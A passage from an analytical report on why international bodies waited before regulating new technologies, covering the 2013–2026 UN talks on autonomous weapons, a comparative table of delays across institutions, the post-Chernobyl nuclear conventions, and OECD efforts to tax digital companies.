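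WHO's response was lighter than the births might have provoked, but some rules already existed. A 1997 European convention forbade editing meant to change a person's descendants, and dozens of countries had similar laws. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate and added little there, while countries with no law could have declined to join. The registry is a weak defence against someone like He, who entered his trial in a Chinese registry only weeks before his announcement. It works better for scientists who want to be seen following the rules, and for journals and funders, which can refuse to deal with anyone who does not follow them.

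Fertility clinics and hospitals are also easier to control than insects. An edited pregnancy needs a licensed doctor and a laboratory. The change passes only to the edited person's descendants, and each child has the ordinary one-in-two chance of inheriting it. National laws can therefore provide most of the control, provided that people can't travel to a country without such a law. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, and three professional societies for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year international moratorium.

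## How talks on autonomous weapons ran for 13 years before drafting began

The parties to the biodiversity treaty ended up arguing over whether to keep monitoring synthetic biology at all. Nearly every government was willing to keep discussing autonomous weapons, but they disagreed over whether the talks should lead to a treaty. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to start writing rules for them.

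### A convention that works without votes

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It is a framework convention, with general provisions in the main text and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and, since 1995, blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Under Article 8, any party may propose a protocol on a new category of weapon, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

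No written rule requires the parties to decide by consensus. Under the CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), they take decisions "in accordance with Article 8", but in a 2001 CCW document they affirmed that they had always proceeded by consensus and never voted. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), both UN officials, point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a state can join a consensus while disliking much of the text. They report complaints that consensus gives every state a veto, and add that several states can "hide behind" the one that objects, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many opponents a proposal has.

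Article 8 offers a partial way around the veto. If a state formally proposes a protocol and a majority of parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from a coalition of campaign groups, puts that majority at 65. Finishing a treaty this way would be harder than starting one, because under the article such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention, which governments adopted without a vote.

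### Five mandates

In 2013 a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, called on countries to stop developing lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. That November, the CCW's parties arranged a first informal meeting of experts. They asked for progressively more in later mandates.

| Year agreed | What the parties asked experts to do | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology | Informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 |
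| 2016 | Explore options and recommend some, as a formal group open to all parties | Eleven guiding principles in 2019 |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and work out "possible measures" | A 2023 report saying that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with the law of war |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026 | An agreed set of elements on 4 September 2026 |
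| 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument | Due in 2028 |

The early meetings produced no commitments. The CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) only takes note of the reports, which the chairs had submitted "under their own responsibility". The formal body that followed, the Group of Governmental Experts, has met every year since 2017, although the parties cancelled its first session because some governments had not paid their dues.

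Under the non-binding guiding principles of 2019, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under the principles, states should also consider the risk that terrorists might acquire such weapons, and should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could all accept this, partly because the principles do not define the weapons or prohibit any.

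At the next review conference, in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating, but the mandate quoted in CCW (2022) covered only "possible measures". Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed a few countries for using the consensus practice to block progress.

The 2023 mandate was a compromise that asked the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's chair, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". It gave states that wanted a treaty the word "instrument" without committing the others to a binding one.

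### What the experts agreed

The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Robert in den Bosch, its Dutch chair, gave delegates a draft in 2024 and revised it during the talks, so they were arguing over wording well before anyone had authorised a treaty.

One of the hardest tasks was defining the weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version of the draft, describes a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. On the last day, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between targets that soldiers have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, and a class of targets within which the machine selects what to hit. A drone sent to find and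 destroy any tank in an area would be an example of the second.

The agreed elements also call for control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of war, and for measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Other provisions were dropped shortly before the end. In a second transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, from a preparatory meeting the following week, Ireland lists several from the chair's June draft, including the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, and legal reviews after a weapon has been modified. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

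### The decision of 21 November 2026

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed legally binding rules, the news agency AFP reported in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

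The delegates reached agreement after four in the morning on the Saturday. They agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, the conference president, Julien Thoni, says in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The text says "elaborate" because some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". It leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

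Treaty supporters thus got a short deadline but no promise of a treaty. One diplomat on their side called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The experts drafting the text will still need consensus to adopt it, so a state that dislikes its direction can wait until 2028 to object.

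### Why some states opposed new rules

The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. States that oppose new rules argue that these duties apply whatever the weapon. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Turkey had stated for the record at the experts' last session that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

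Neither government said what evidence would change its mind, so their positions amount to refusal, even if both are willing to keep talking. Other states made arguments about timing. The United States listed questions on which the experts had run out of time, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and for states to share how they apply the law in practice. India also wanted "sufficient time" and warned against stigmatising new technology. Both arguments are versions of the ripeness criterion, and the United States at least specified what members would study.

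Singapore called a binding treaty "premature" for a political reason. It said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. The objection is serious because a ban that only unarmed states accept protects few people. Further study can't answer the objection unless it also persuades the military powers.

### Why others called it obstruction

Austria told the same meeting that another mandate for discussion would not settle any of the outstanding issues. Brazil, Mexico, Ireland, Norway and New Zealand all wanted to negotiate next, and Norway said delegates could resolve the remaining questions during the negotiations. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, used a dozen words for "finished" to say that the experts' mandate was over.

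Campaigners had counted supporters of a binding instrument for years. Stop Killer Robots put the number at 130 countries in August 2026. The AFP report in Geo News says about 100 countries supported one at the November talks. The higher figure presumably includes countries outside the convention. By either count, the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting a large majority.

Critics also pointed to disputes that had nothing to do with weapons. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, reported that the parties could not confirm their rules of procedure at their annual meeting in 2023. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in 2024 Russia would confirm the rules only with restrictions on observers, so the parties met informally. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes.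 The experts' own sessions continued, however, and produced the 2026 text.

### What changed on the battlefield

When the talks began, the weapons closest to full autonomy were mostly defensive guns that shot down incoming missiles, along with a few munitions that circled until they detected an enemy radar. The argument that it was too early to write rules was stronger then, because there was little combat use to examine.

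In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, a year earlier, forces allied with Libya's government had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but its report does not establish that a drone chose and killed anyone without human help. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking targets by themselves, on a small scale. Both armies in Ukraine had a strong reason to develop this ability, because jamming the radio link can stop a remotely piloted drone but not one that can finish the attack alone.

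By June 2026, autonomous weapons were "already a reality" and spreading fast, according to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November is more cautious, citing activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not in widespread use. The ICRC counts any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which probably includes some older systems. Stop Killer Robots cites American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza, but as examples of military AI more broadly. Software that suggests targets to officers raises related worries, but it is not an autonomous weapon if a person still decides on each attack.

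There is good evidence that drones able to attack on their own have reached the battlefield since 2013, but the evidence on how often they have attacked on their own is poor. Armies rarely publish such figures, and investigators can seldom tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program made the final decision to attack.

### The route through New York

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, won 152 votes and requested a report from the Secretary-General. A second led to consultations in New York in May 2025. These included sessions on ethics and security as well as law, according to the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states backed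 a resolution in November 2025 asking the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation".

The majority could have used the Assembly to replace the Geneva talks, but was using it to put pressure on them. Ebo and Prizeman describe two precedents. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. In 2017 a conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part. A vote on autonomous weapons could produce a treaty like the second, without the states that have the weapons. South Africa wanted negotiations, but in September 2026 it warned against moving them out of the convention because it wanted all states to take part.

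### Waiting or deadlock?

The talks easily pass the first two parts of the test for deliberate waiting, because Article 8 gave the parties authority and they considered rules repeatedly. The third part is whether they chose to hold off, and the answer depends on the date.

At first the parties were deliberately waiting. In 2013 few governments wanted a treaty yet, there was little agreement on what the weapons were, and the parties had arranged for experts to meet and report. In 2016 they also acknowledged the convention's "key role" in monitoring new weapons. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, which gave the other parties something concrete to accept or reject. By the 2021 conference the idea had broad support but still failed, so that decision is better described as deadlock. The procedural disputes of the next few years support this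 reading, since barring observers doesn't help anyone learn about the weapons.

The work from 2024 to 2026 is harder to classify. The American delegation said that agreement on how to characterise the weapons had "long eluded" the group, partly because the technology was changing so fast. The experts did reach agreement, which suggests that some of the delay was useful. However, the deletions in the final week suggest that waiting was not always necessary, because the deleted provisions had appeared in earlier drafts and many states considered them ready.

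The majority's own conduct also suggests that deadlock alone does not explain the delay. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 parties willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, one more than Article 8 requires to call a conference. Some of the 66 might not have signed a formal proposal over Russian and American objections. But the supporters had two ways to start without consensus, and before November they had used neither. Although Russia could block a decision in Geneva, the others stayed there partly because they thought a treaty without the military powers would be worth much less.

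## What ended the waiting

Governments took 13 years to start writing rules for autonomous weapons, while the FSB took about one year to start on stablecoins. The table compares these waits with the others, measuring each from the year members arranged to follow a subject to the year they assigned someone to work on rules for it. The last row adds nuclear accidents, which are handled by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy.

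| Body | Technology | Watching began | Drafting began | Years between | Form of waiting | What seems to have ended it | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL | Electronic commerce | 1984 | 1992 | 8 | Study | Growing use of EDI, after a recommendation had failed | Model law, binding only where enacted |
| WTO, all members | Digital tariffs | 1998 | Never | 28, until the promise lapsed | Standstill and study | An expiry date, with no consensus to extend | None |
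| WTO, a group of members | Digital trade | 1998 | 2019 | 21 | Study | Some members' refusal to wait for consensus | Treaty for those that ratify, not yet in force |
| ICAO | Large drones on international flights | 2005 | 2014 | 9 | Guidance | Operators' need for common certificates | Binding, but states may notify differences |
| Biodiversity parties | Synthetic biology | 2010 | Not begun | 16 so far | Expert groups and horizon scanning | Nothing yet | Non-binding decisions |
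| CCW parties | Autonomous weapons | 2013 | 2026 | 13 | Talks | The end of the experts' mandate | Undecided |
| IMO | Autonomous ships | 2017 | 2022 | 5 | Review of treaties, then a trial code | A finished review and a timetable | Voluntary, with a binding code planned for 2032 |
| FSB | Stablecoins | 2018 | 2019 | 1 | Indicators | Libra | Non-binding recommendations |
| FSB | Crypto-assets in general | 2018 | 2022 | 4 | Indicators | The market's growth in 2021 | Non-binding recommendations |
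| Basel Committee | Banks' crypto-assets | 2018 | 2019 | 1 | Surveys | No single event | Not binding in law, but members promise to adopt it |
| IAEA | Nuclear accidents | 1979 | 1986 | 7 | Guidelines | The Chernobyl accident | Conventions that bind their parties |

Some of the dates when the waiting ended are a matter of judgement. ICAO adopted a short binding text in 2012 that mostly covered permission to fly. The chair of the weapons talks gave delegates a draft in 2024, two years before anyone authorised an instrument. IMO members began their voluntary code in 2022 and do not plan to draft the binding one until 2028.

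The length of the wait depends a good deal on the kind of body. The four longest waits were all at conferences where one member can, in practice, block a binding text. The standard-setters, which also decide by consensus, took one to four years, but their members find it easier to agree to a text that is not legally binding. UNCITRAL, ICAO and IMO, where a lone objector cannot normally stop the work, took five to nine years. An event that prompts one of these bodies to act within months might therefore have little effect on another.

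### Deadlines

The most common cause was a deadline members had set in advance, which forced a decision in three cases. The weapons experts' mandate ran out at the end of 2026, so the parties had to renew it, replace it or end the work. IMO's timetable for its voluntary code slipped from 2024 to 2026, but the committee kept working towards it. The WTO's waiting also ended because of an expiry date, but no rules resulted.

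The WTO's deadline applied to the standstill itself. Members only had to decide by March 2026 whether to continue it, whereas experts at IMO and in the weapons talks had to give members a text by a certain date. Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce* describes the 1998 work programme as exploratory and non-negotiating, so members who wanted binding rules had to start separate talks.

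For a deadline to work, people with authority also have to be present when it arrives. In September 2026 Cameroon, which had hosted the Yaoundé conference, told WTO members in a paper that most ministers generally leave after two days, before the decision-making begins. The paper, quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), lists the conferences of 2017, 2022, 2024 and 2026 as examples.

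A deadline explains when a body acts better than it explains why. Members who want no rules seldom agree to a date for finishing them, so a firm timetable may be a sign that most of the resistance has already gone. IMO's members adopted their timetable after they had reviewed the treaties and identified the clauses that needed changing.

### Users who needed a rule

UNCITRAL and ICAO best fit the idea that bodies wait until a technology settles, but neither electronic trading nor drones had really settled. Within a few years of UNCITRAL's 1992 decision, the web had changed how most people traded electronically. The model law remained usable because its drafters had not tied it to a particular technique. Drones were still changing quickly in 2014.

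The legal obstacles changed less than the technology did. Requirements for paper documents and Article 8 of the Chicago Convention stood in the way of people who wanted to use the technology, which gave them reason to ask for a common rule. Crypto-asset companies had no such reason in 2018, because they could trade in most countries without one.

Several bodies have started drafting before the technology settled, though drafting may be easier afterward. IMO's members began drafting while crewless ships were still rare, and delegates finally agreed on how to describe autonomous weapons while the technology was changing fast.

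### Diverging laws

Diverging national laws explain few of the starting dates, although officials often mention them, as UNCITRAL's did in 1996 and ICAO's Legal Committee did in October 2026. UNCITRAL began its general law to prevent divergence, when hardly any country had such a law. Divergence better explains its 2001 law on electronic signatures, since several governments had already legislated. For small drones, national rules multiplied and ICAO responded only with model regulations. Divergence may explain so few dates partly because it is gradual, so there is no particular day on which members have to respond.

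### One company's plan

The announcement of Libra explains one row, the FSB's early work on stablecoins. Finance ministers could not count on having time to watch Libra grow, as they could with other crypto-assets. Nobody made a comparable announcement in the other cases. If a trade minister had learned in 1998 that one firm was about to deliver most of the world's films by download, the WTO's members might have defined "electronic transmission" much sooner, but that is a guess.

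### Leading states

Changes of position by leading states have mostly affected how strong a rule is or how many countries follow it. In December 2017 the Trump administration pressed for the separate WTO talks on electronic commerce, but the United States stayed out when the group adopted its interim arrangements in March 2026 (Kanth 2026, *MC14*). In banking, American and British refusals led members of the Basel Committee to reopen a standard it had already finished.

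In the weapons talks, majority support achieved little without the leading states. Halfway through the November 2026 conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Russia were still reluctant, and the conference did not commit to a binding instrument.

### Disasters and policy windows

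Political scientists who study how subjects reach a government's agenda would not expect a disaster to be enough by itself to end the waiting. The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately, in "streams", and that a proposal has its chance when the three come together in a "policy window". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) stresses that these windows are brief and that the strongest proposals are already thought through and easy to carry out.

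Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, made the idea precise enough to test. He defined potential focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm, or reveal possible harm, to a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. He called them "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which will change anything.

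Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in the US Congress over laws on cleaning up oil. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to the accident's intangible effects and an already highly polarised debate.

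*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews later work suggesting that single events seldom create an opportunity for policy change. More often, experience with a problem builds up until people act. On bitterly contested subjects, attention can even hinder action, because each side fills the debate with its own account of what went wrong.

DeLeo and colleagues also see no sharp line between an event and a rapidly rising statistic. The FSB's move to general rules is a good example, because the crypto market's rapid growth seems to have prompted it before TerraUSD and FTX failed.

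Much of this research concerns the United States, where a law needs a majority or somewhat more to pass. An international conference usually needs nearly every government to agree, so an event has to alarm the governments that can block a text as well as those that already wanted one.

### Chernobyl

Chernobyl is the best evidence that a disaster can end a wait quickly. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government gave its neighbours little information, and late. Lawyers had trouble finding any rule that obliged it to do more. On 26 September, five months after the accident, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one on notifying other states of a nuclear accident and one on assistance after it.

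| Date in 1986 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April | The reactor explodes |
| 21 May | The IAEA's Board orders the drafting of two agreements |
| 21 July to 15 August | Experts from 62 countries agree on both texts by consensus |
| 26 September | The IAEA's General Conference adopts them, and states begin to sign |
| 27 October | The notification convention enters into force |

The last step, entry into force, was quick because the convention needed only three states, a state could join by signature alone, and the text took effect 30 days after the third state joined. The assistance convention took effect in February 1987.

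*International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) reports that IAEA members had discussed emergency assistance since 1958 and worked on a multilateral agreement in the 1960s, but concluded that it was unattainable. In 1967 the agency instead circulated model agreements that groups of states could adapt, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*.

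Three Mile Island revived the idea. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to convene a group to prepare a convention. Members recognised the benefits of a binding agreement but expected the negotiations to take time. They chose to wait and develop advisory norms first, which negotiators might later use for a treaty. The United States had backed a convention several years before members wrote one, so support from a leading state was not enough.

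The IAEA published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents and exchanging information in 1985. After Chernobyl its staff turned them into two working drafts, which were ready when the experts arrived in July. Because the drafts already addressed what a useful warning contains and who directs a foreign rescue team, the experts could spend most of their four weeks on the disputed points. In terms of the two-period model, the agency had done most of the drafting while it was still watching, before the danger became clear.

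The main dispute was over nuclear weapons. Several governments wanted states to also report accidents involving weapons and weapons tests. IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) includes the record of the final session, where the American expert said that until the previous day he had been under instructions to oppose any mention of weapons activities, even an implicit one. He then accepted an article under which states "may" report other accidents. China and Britain said they would do so. Italy reserved its position because the state where an accident happened had to report it only if that state judged it significant for the safety of other countries.

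Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer, makes the same criticism in the 2006 volume. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union maintained that the release did no harm abroad. Pelzer concludes that, had the convention already been in force, Moscow would probably not have given notice, and would have been within its rights. He finds the assistance convention just as weak, because a state may ask for help and another may decline. The final text is weaker than the staff's working draft, and it was finished quickly partly because it left out what governments would not accept.

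The other treaties that followed Chernobyl took much longer. Members adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants in 1994 and one on spent fuel and radioactive waste in 1997. The IAEA had also published non-binding safety standards for reactors before the accident, so existing guidelines alone don't explain how quickly members adopted the notification convention in 1986. That convention also requires little beyond naming a contact point from a state that never has an accident, whereas a safety treaty affects how a state runs its own power stations.

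The politics were also unusually favourable. In May 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, so the government with most to lose from a duty to report accidents was asking for a treaty. The explosion had caused this change of position, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. In Kingdon's terms, a problem, a ready proposal and a political opening came together that summer.

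The convention has 136 parties today, including several international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

### Shocks without a treaty

Three Mile Island is a useful comparison because the same agency dealt with the same subject seven years earlier. Little radioactive material escaped, and other countries had no reason to fear it. Members responded by exchanging more information, setting up teams to review plant safety, and producing the guidelines. That work gave the experts of 1986 much more to start from.

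The explanation differs from shock to shock. When drones were sighted at Gatwick, rules already banned such flights, but there was no way to catch the operator. When gene-edited twins were born in China, dozens of countries already had laws against such editing, and WHO's experts went on to produce a governance framework. The UN panel's report on drones in Libya did not persuade the December 2021 weapons conference to open negotiations, and the states that could block a treaty had not been the victims.

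Chemical accidents are a closer comparison to Chernobyl. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, far more than died in the Chernobyl explosion and its immediate aftermath. Most of the harm stayed inside India, and no notification treaty followed within months. Watanabe reports that by 1987 the UN Environment Programme had proposed conventions on chemical accidents modeled on the two nuclear ones. European governments adopted a regional treaty on industrial accidents in 1992.

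The shocks that led to no treaty therefore failed to do so for different reasons. Some exposed no gap in the law, some caused no harm across borders, and others came when there was no text to work from or when states able to block a treaty did not consent. Chernobyl faced none of these obstacles. The COVID-19 pandemic crossed borders, but WHO's members had no draft comparable to the one available after Chernobyl, and they adopted their pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

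### Limits of the comparison

The table has only eleven rows, and they are not independent, since three concern the same crypto market and two the same WTO work programme. The cases were also chosen because waiting was on record. This leaves out bodies that wrote rules at once or never discussed a technology, so the table cannot show how often a deadline or a disaster fails to prompt action. The nuclear case is an exception, included because a disaster ended the wait so quickly.

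It is less certain what triggered the end of a wait than when it ended. People identify triggers afterwards, and a dramatic event is a more appealing explanation than a working group finishing its list. The FSB's crypto framework, for example, is attributed to the collapse of FTX, although the draft came first. Checking whether drafting began before the supposed trigger removes such mistakes, but it cannot show which of several earlier causes mattered.

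Testing a prediction would give better evidence, and that will be possible in 2028, when IMO's members plan to draft their binding code on ships and the weapons experts are due to finish their text. If deadlines matter most, both groups should come close to their dates, but if the power to block matters more, the ship code should move ahead while the weapons text stalls.

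## What waiting cost, and what early rules cost

The length of a wait is a poor guide to the harm it does. UNCITRAL studied electronic commerce for eight years, and the delay seems to have done little harm. The FSB watched crypto-assets for only four years, from 2018 to 2022, but in May 2022 investors in TerraUSD and its companion token, Luna, together lost more than $40 billion. Judging a wait means comparing what happened with what would have happened under an early rule, which nobody can observe.

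### Seven kinds of cost

Waiting can be costly in four ways and acting early in three.

| Cost | How to measure it | Why the comparison is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting:** losses in the gap before a rule applies | Count the harm, then estimate how much a rule would have prevented | Governments might have adopted the rule late or enforced it badly |
| **Waiting:** fragmentation | Count the differing national rules, what companies spend on following them, and the disputes they cause | Countries often diverge even when they have a common text |
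| **Waiting:** entrenchment | Compare the price of the same change at different dates | A technology may be harder to change because people find it useful |
| **Waiting:** lost bargaining power | Compare the terms that leading states offered or accepted at different dates | Governments seldom reveal the worst deal they would have taken |
| **Acting early:** stale rules | Count amendments, waivers and provisions that nobody applies | A later rule can go stale too |
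| **Acting early:** low participation | Count the parties, and check whether the states with the technology are among them | States that stayed out might have refused a later treaty as well |
| **Acting early:** benefits forgone | Compare use of the technology in places with and without the rule | Nobody can count products that never existed |

News reports usually give the total harm, which overstates what waiting cost. A better estimate multiplies the total by the share that fell in countries where the rule would have been in force, and by the share of that harm it would have prevented. Nearly six years after FATF issued its detailed crypto standard, about three in ten of the countries it had assessed largely complied. If a rule against coins like TerraUSD had been adopted as widely, and had prevented half the losses where it applied, waiting would have cost about $6 billion ($40 billion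 × 0.3 × 0.5). Both shares are guesses, but treating the full $40 billion as the cost of waiting also relies on a guess, that an early rule would have worked perfectly everywhere.

The costs also overlap. If a country gives up on a common rule and passes its own tax, it adds to fragmentation but recovers some of the revenue it was losing. Adding the lost revenue to the cost of fragmentation would count part of the cost twice.

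### How digital companies escaped profit taxes

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a *permanent establishment* there, meaning a fixed place of business such as a branch or a factory. A search engine or an online marketplace can earn large sums from a country's residents without having one there. Most governments base their tax treaties on a model that the OECD maintains, so its tax committee was the obvious body to change the rule.

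As early as October 1998, ministers meeting in Ottawa endorsed five principles for taxing electronic commerce: neutrality, efficiency, certainty and simplicity, effectiveness and fairness, and flexibility. The committee had advised them that existing tax rules could put these principles into practice, according to the OECD's *Addressing the Tax Challenges of the Digital Economy* (2015). Neutrality in particular was a reason to leave the rules alone. Foreign mail-order firms, like foreign websites, paid no profit tax in their customers' countries, so a special tax on websites would have favoured mail-order firms.

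In January 1999 the committee set up an expert group on business profits. It asked the group to examine the treaty rules and possible alternatives, and expected much of the work to be "to monitor developments", according to the mandate that the OECD printed with the group's final report. The waiting was deliberate from the start, since the committee had authority over the model treaty, considered changing it and assigned a named group to watch developments.

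At least 33 people attended the group's meetings. Eighteen were government officials, two were academics, and 13 came from companies, business associations and advisory firms, including Microsoft, eBay, IBM and KPMG. They examined some radical ideas, including a "virtual" permanent establishment for companies that did business in a country only online, a tax withheld from payments for electronic commerce, and a formula for dividing a multinational's worldwide profits among countries.

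In its final report, released in 2005, the group concluded that it would not be appropriate to make such changes "at this time". It had found no evidence that the internet had significantly reduced the tax revenues of countries that import capital. It also wanted broad agreement that an alternative was clearly better before anyone changed a large network of treaties. No comments on its draft supported a fundamental change, though most commenters represented businesses or tax advisers.

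The group's test was not well suited to the problem because it looked for a fall in existing revenue, but the profits at issue came mostly from new businesses that these countries had never taxed. Revenue could keep rising while a growing share of the economy stayed outside the tax base. The FSB's indicators had a similar gap when Libra appeared, because they measured existing markets.

The OECD did write one early rule in this period. Since 2003, under its commentary on the model treaty, a server can be a permanent establishment if the company using it has it at its disposal, but a website cannot. This made sense when a company's sales ran on an identifiable machine. Once companies could spread their computing across data centres in several countries, the location of a server had little to do with the location of customers.

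### Monitoring again in 2015

In 2013, after public anger at multinationals that paid little tax, the OECD and the G20 began a joint project on tax avoidance. A task force on the digital economy spent two years on the question the earlier group had left open. It considered a new taxing right based on "significant economic presence", a withholding tax on digital transactions, and an "equalisation levy" meant to treat foreign and domestic sellers equally. In 2015 it recommended none of them "at this stage". Its members expected other measures against tax avoidance to solve part of the problem. They agreed to monitor the digital economy and report again by 2020.

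Two of the three options closely resembled ideas from the 2005 report. Ten more years of watching had produced a far better description of digital business but few new remedies. The 2015 decision is therefore harder to defend than the one in 2005, when Google had been listed for only a year and governments could reasonably doubt how large the problem would get.

Despite the task force's decision, countries could still introduce any of the three options in national law, provided they respected their treaties. The task force made a stronger recommendation on consumption taxes, telling countries to follow OECD guidelines for collecting tax on online purchases in the customer's country. Work on consumption taxes had started much earlier, with OECD guidelines in 2001 and 2003.

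### National taxes and the 2021 agreement

India introduced an equalisation levy of 6% on foreign online advertising in 2016. By 2018 the OECD was reporting a growing number of "uncoordinated, unilateral actions taken since 2015". France adopted a 3% digital services tax in 2019, and Britain followed in 2020 with a 2% tax. Austria, Italy, Spain and Turkey passed their own versions, with rates up to 7.5%.

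Governments charge these taxes on revenue because their treaties restrict taxes on profit. This makes them crude. A 3% tax on revenue takes 7.5% of the profit of a company with a 40% margin, but 30% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin. A company that makes a loss still has to pay.

Over 130 countries agreed in principle on a common solution in October 2021, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The first half, called Pillar One, would apply to multinationals with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. The countries where these companies made their sales could tax a quarter of the profit above that 10% line, and in return governments would abolish their digital services taxes.

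Suppose a company makes a profit of €30 billion on revenue of €100 billion. The first €10 billion of profit is still taxed where it is now, and the market countries can tax a quarter of the other €20 billion, or €5 billion. A country with 4% of the company's sales can tax €200 million of that profit, which brings in €50 million at a rate of 25%. A 2% tax on its €4 billion of sales would bring in €80 million, if all of them were taxable. Some governments with digital taxes would therefore have given up revenue in exchange for a more stable system and an end to American threats.

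In October 2023 the OECD published the text of a treaty to implement Amount A of Pillar One. The OECD's *Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges* (2023) acknowledges that a few countries still disagreed with some points, and Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention* names them as Brazil, Colombia and India. The bigger obstacle was the condition for entry into force. Mondaq's *Text of Multilateral Convention on Amount A of Pillar One Released* explains that at least 30 jurisdictions must join, including the home countries of at least 60% of the multinationals the treaty is expected to cover. Nearly half of those companies are American, so the treaty cannot take effect without the United States.

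Governments missed their deadline for finishing the treaty, no country has signed it, and in 2025 the Trump administration withdrew American support. The other half of the 2021 deal, a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, went ahead. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) records an agreement among 147 countries and jurisdictions on how to apply it, with special treatment for companies whose home country already taxes them enough.

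### The position in 2026

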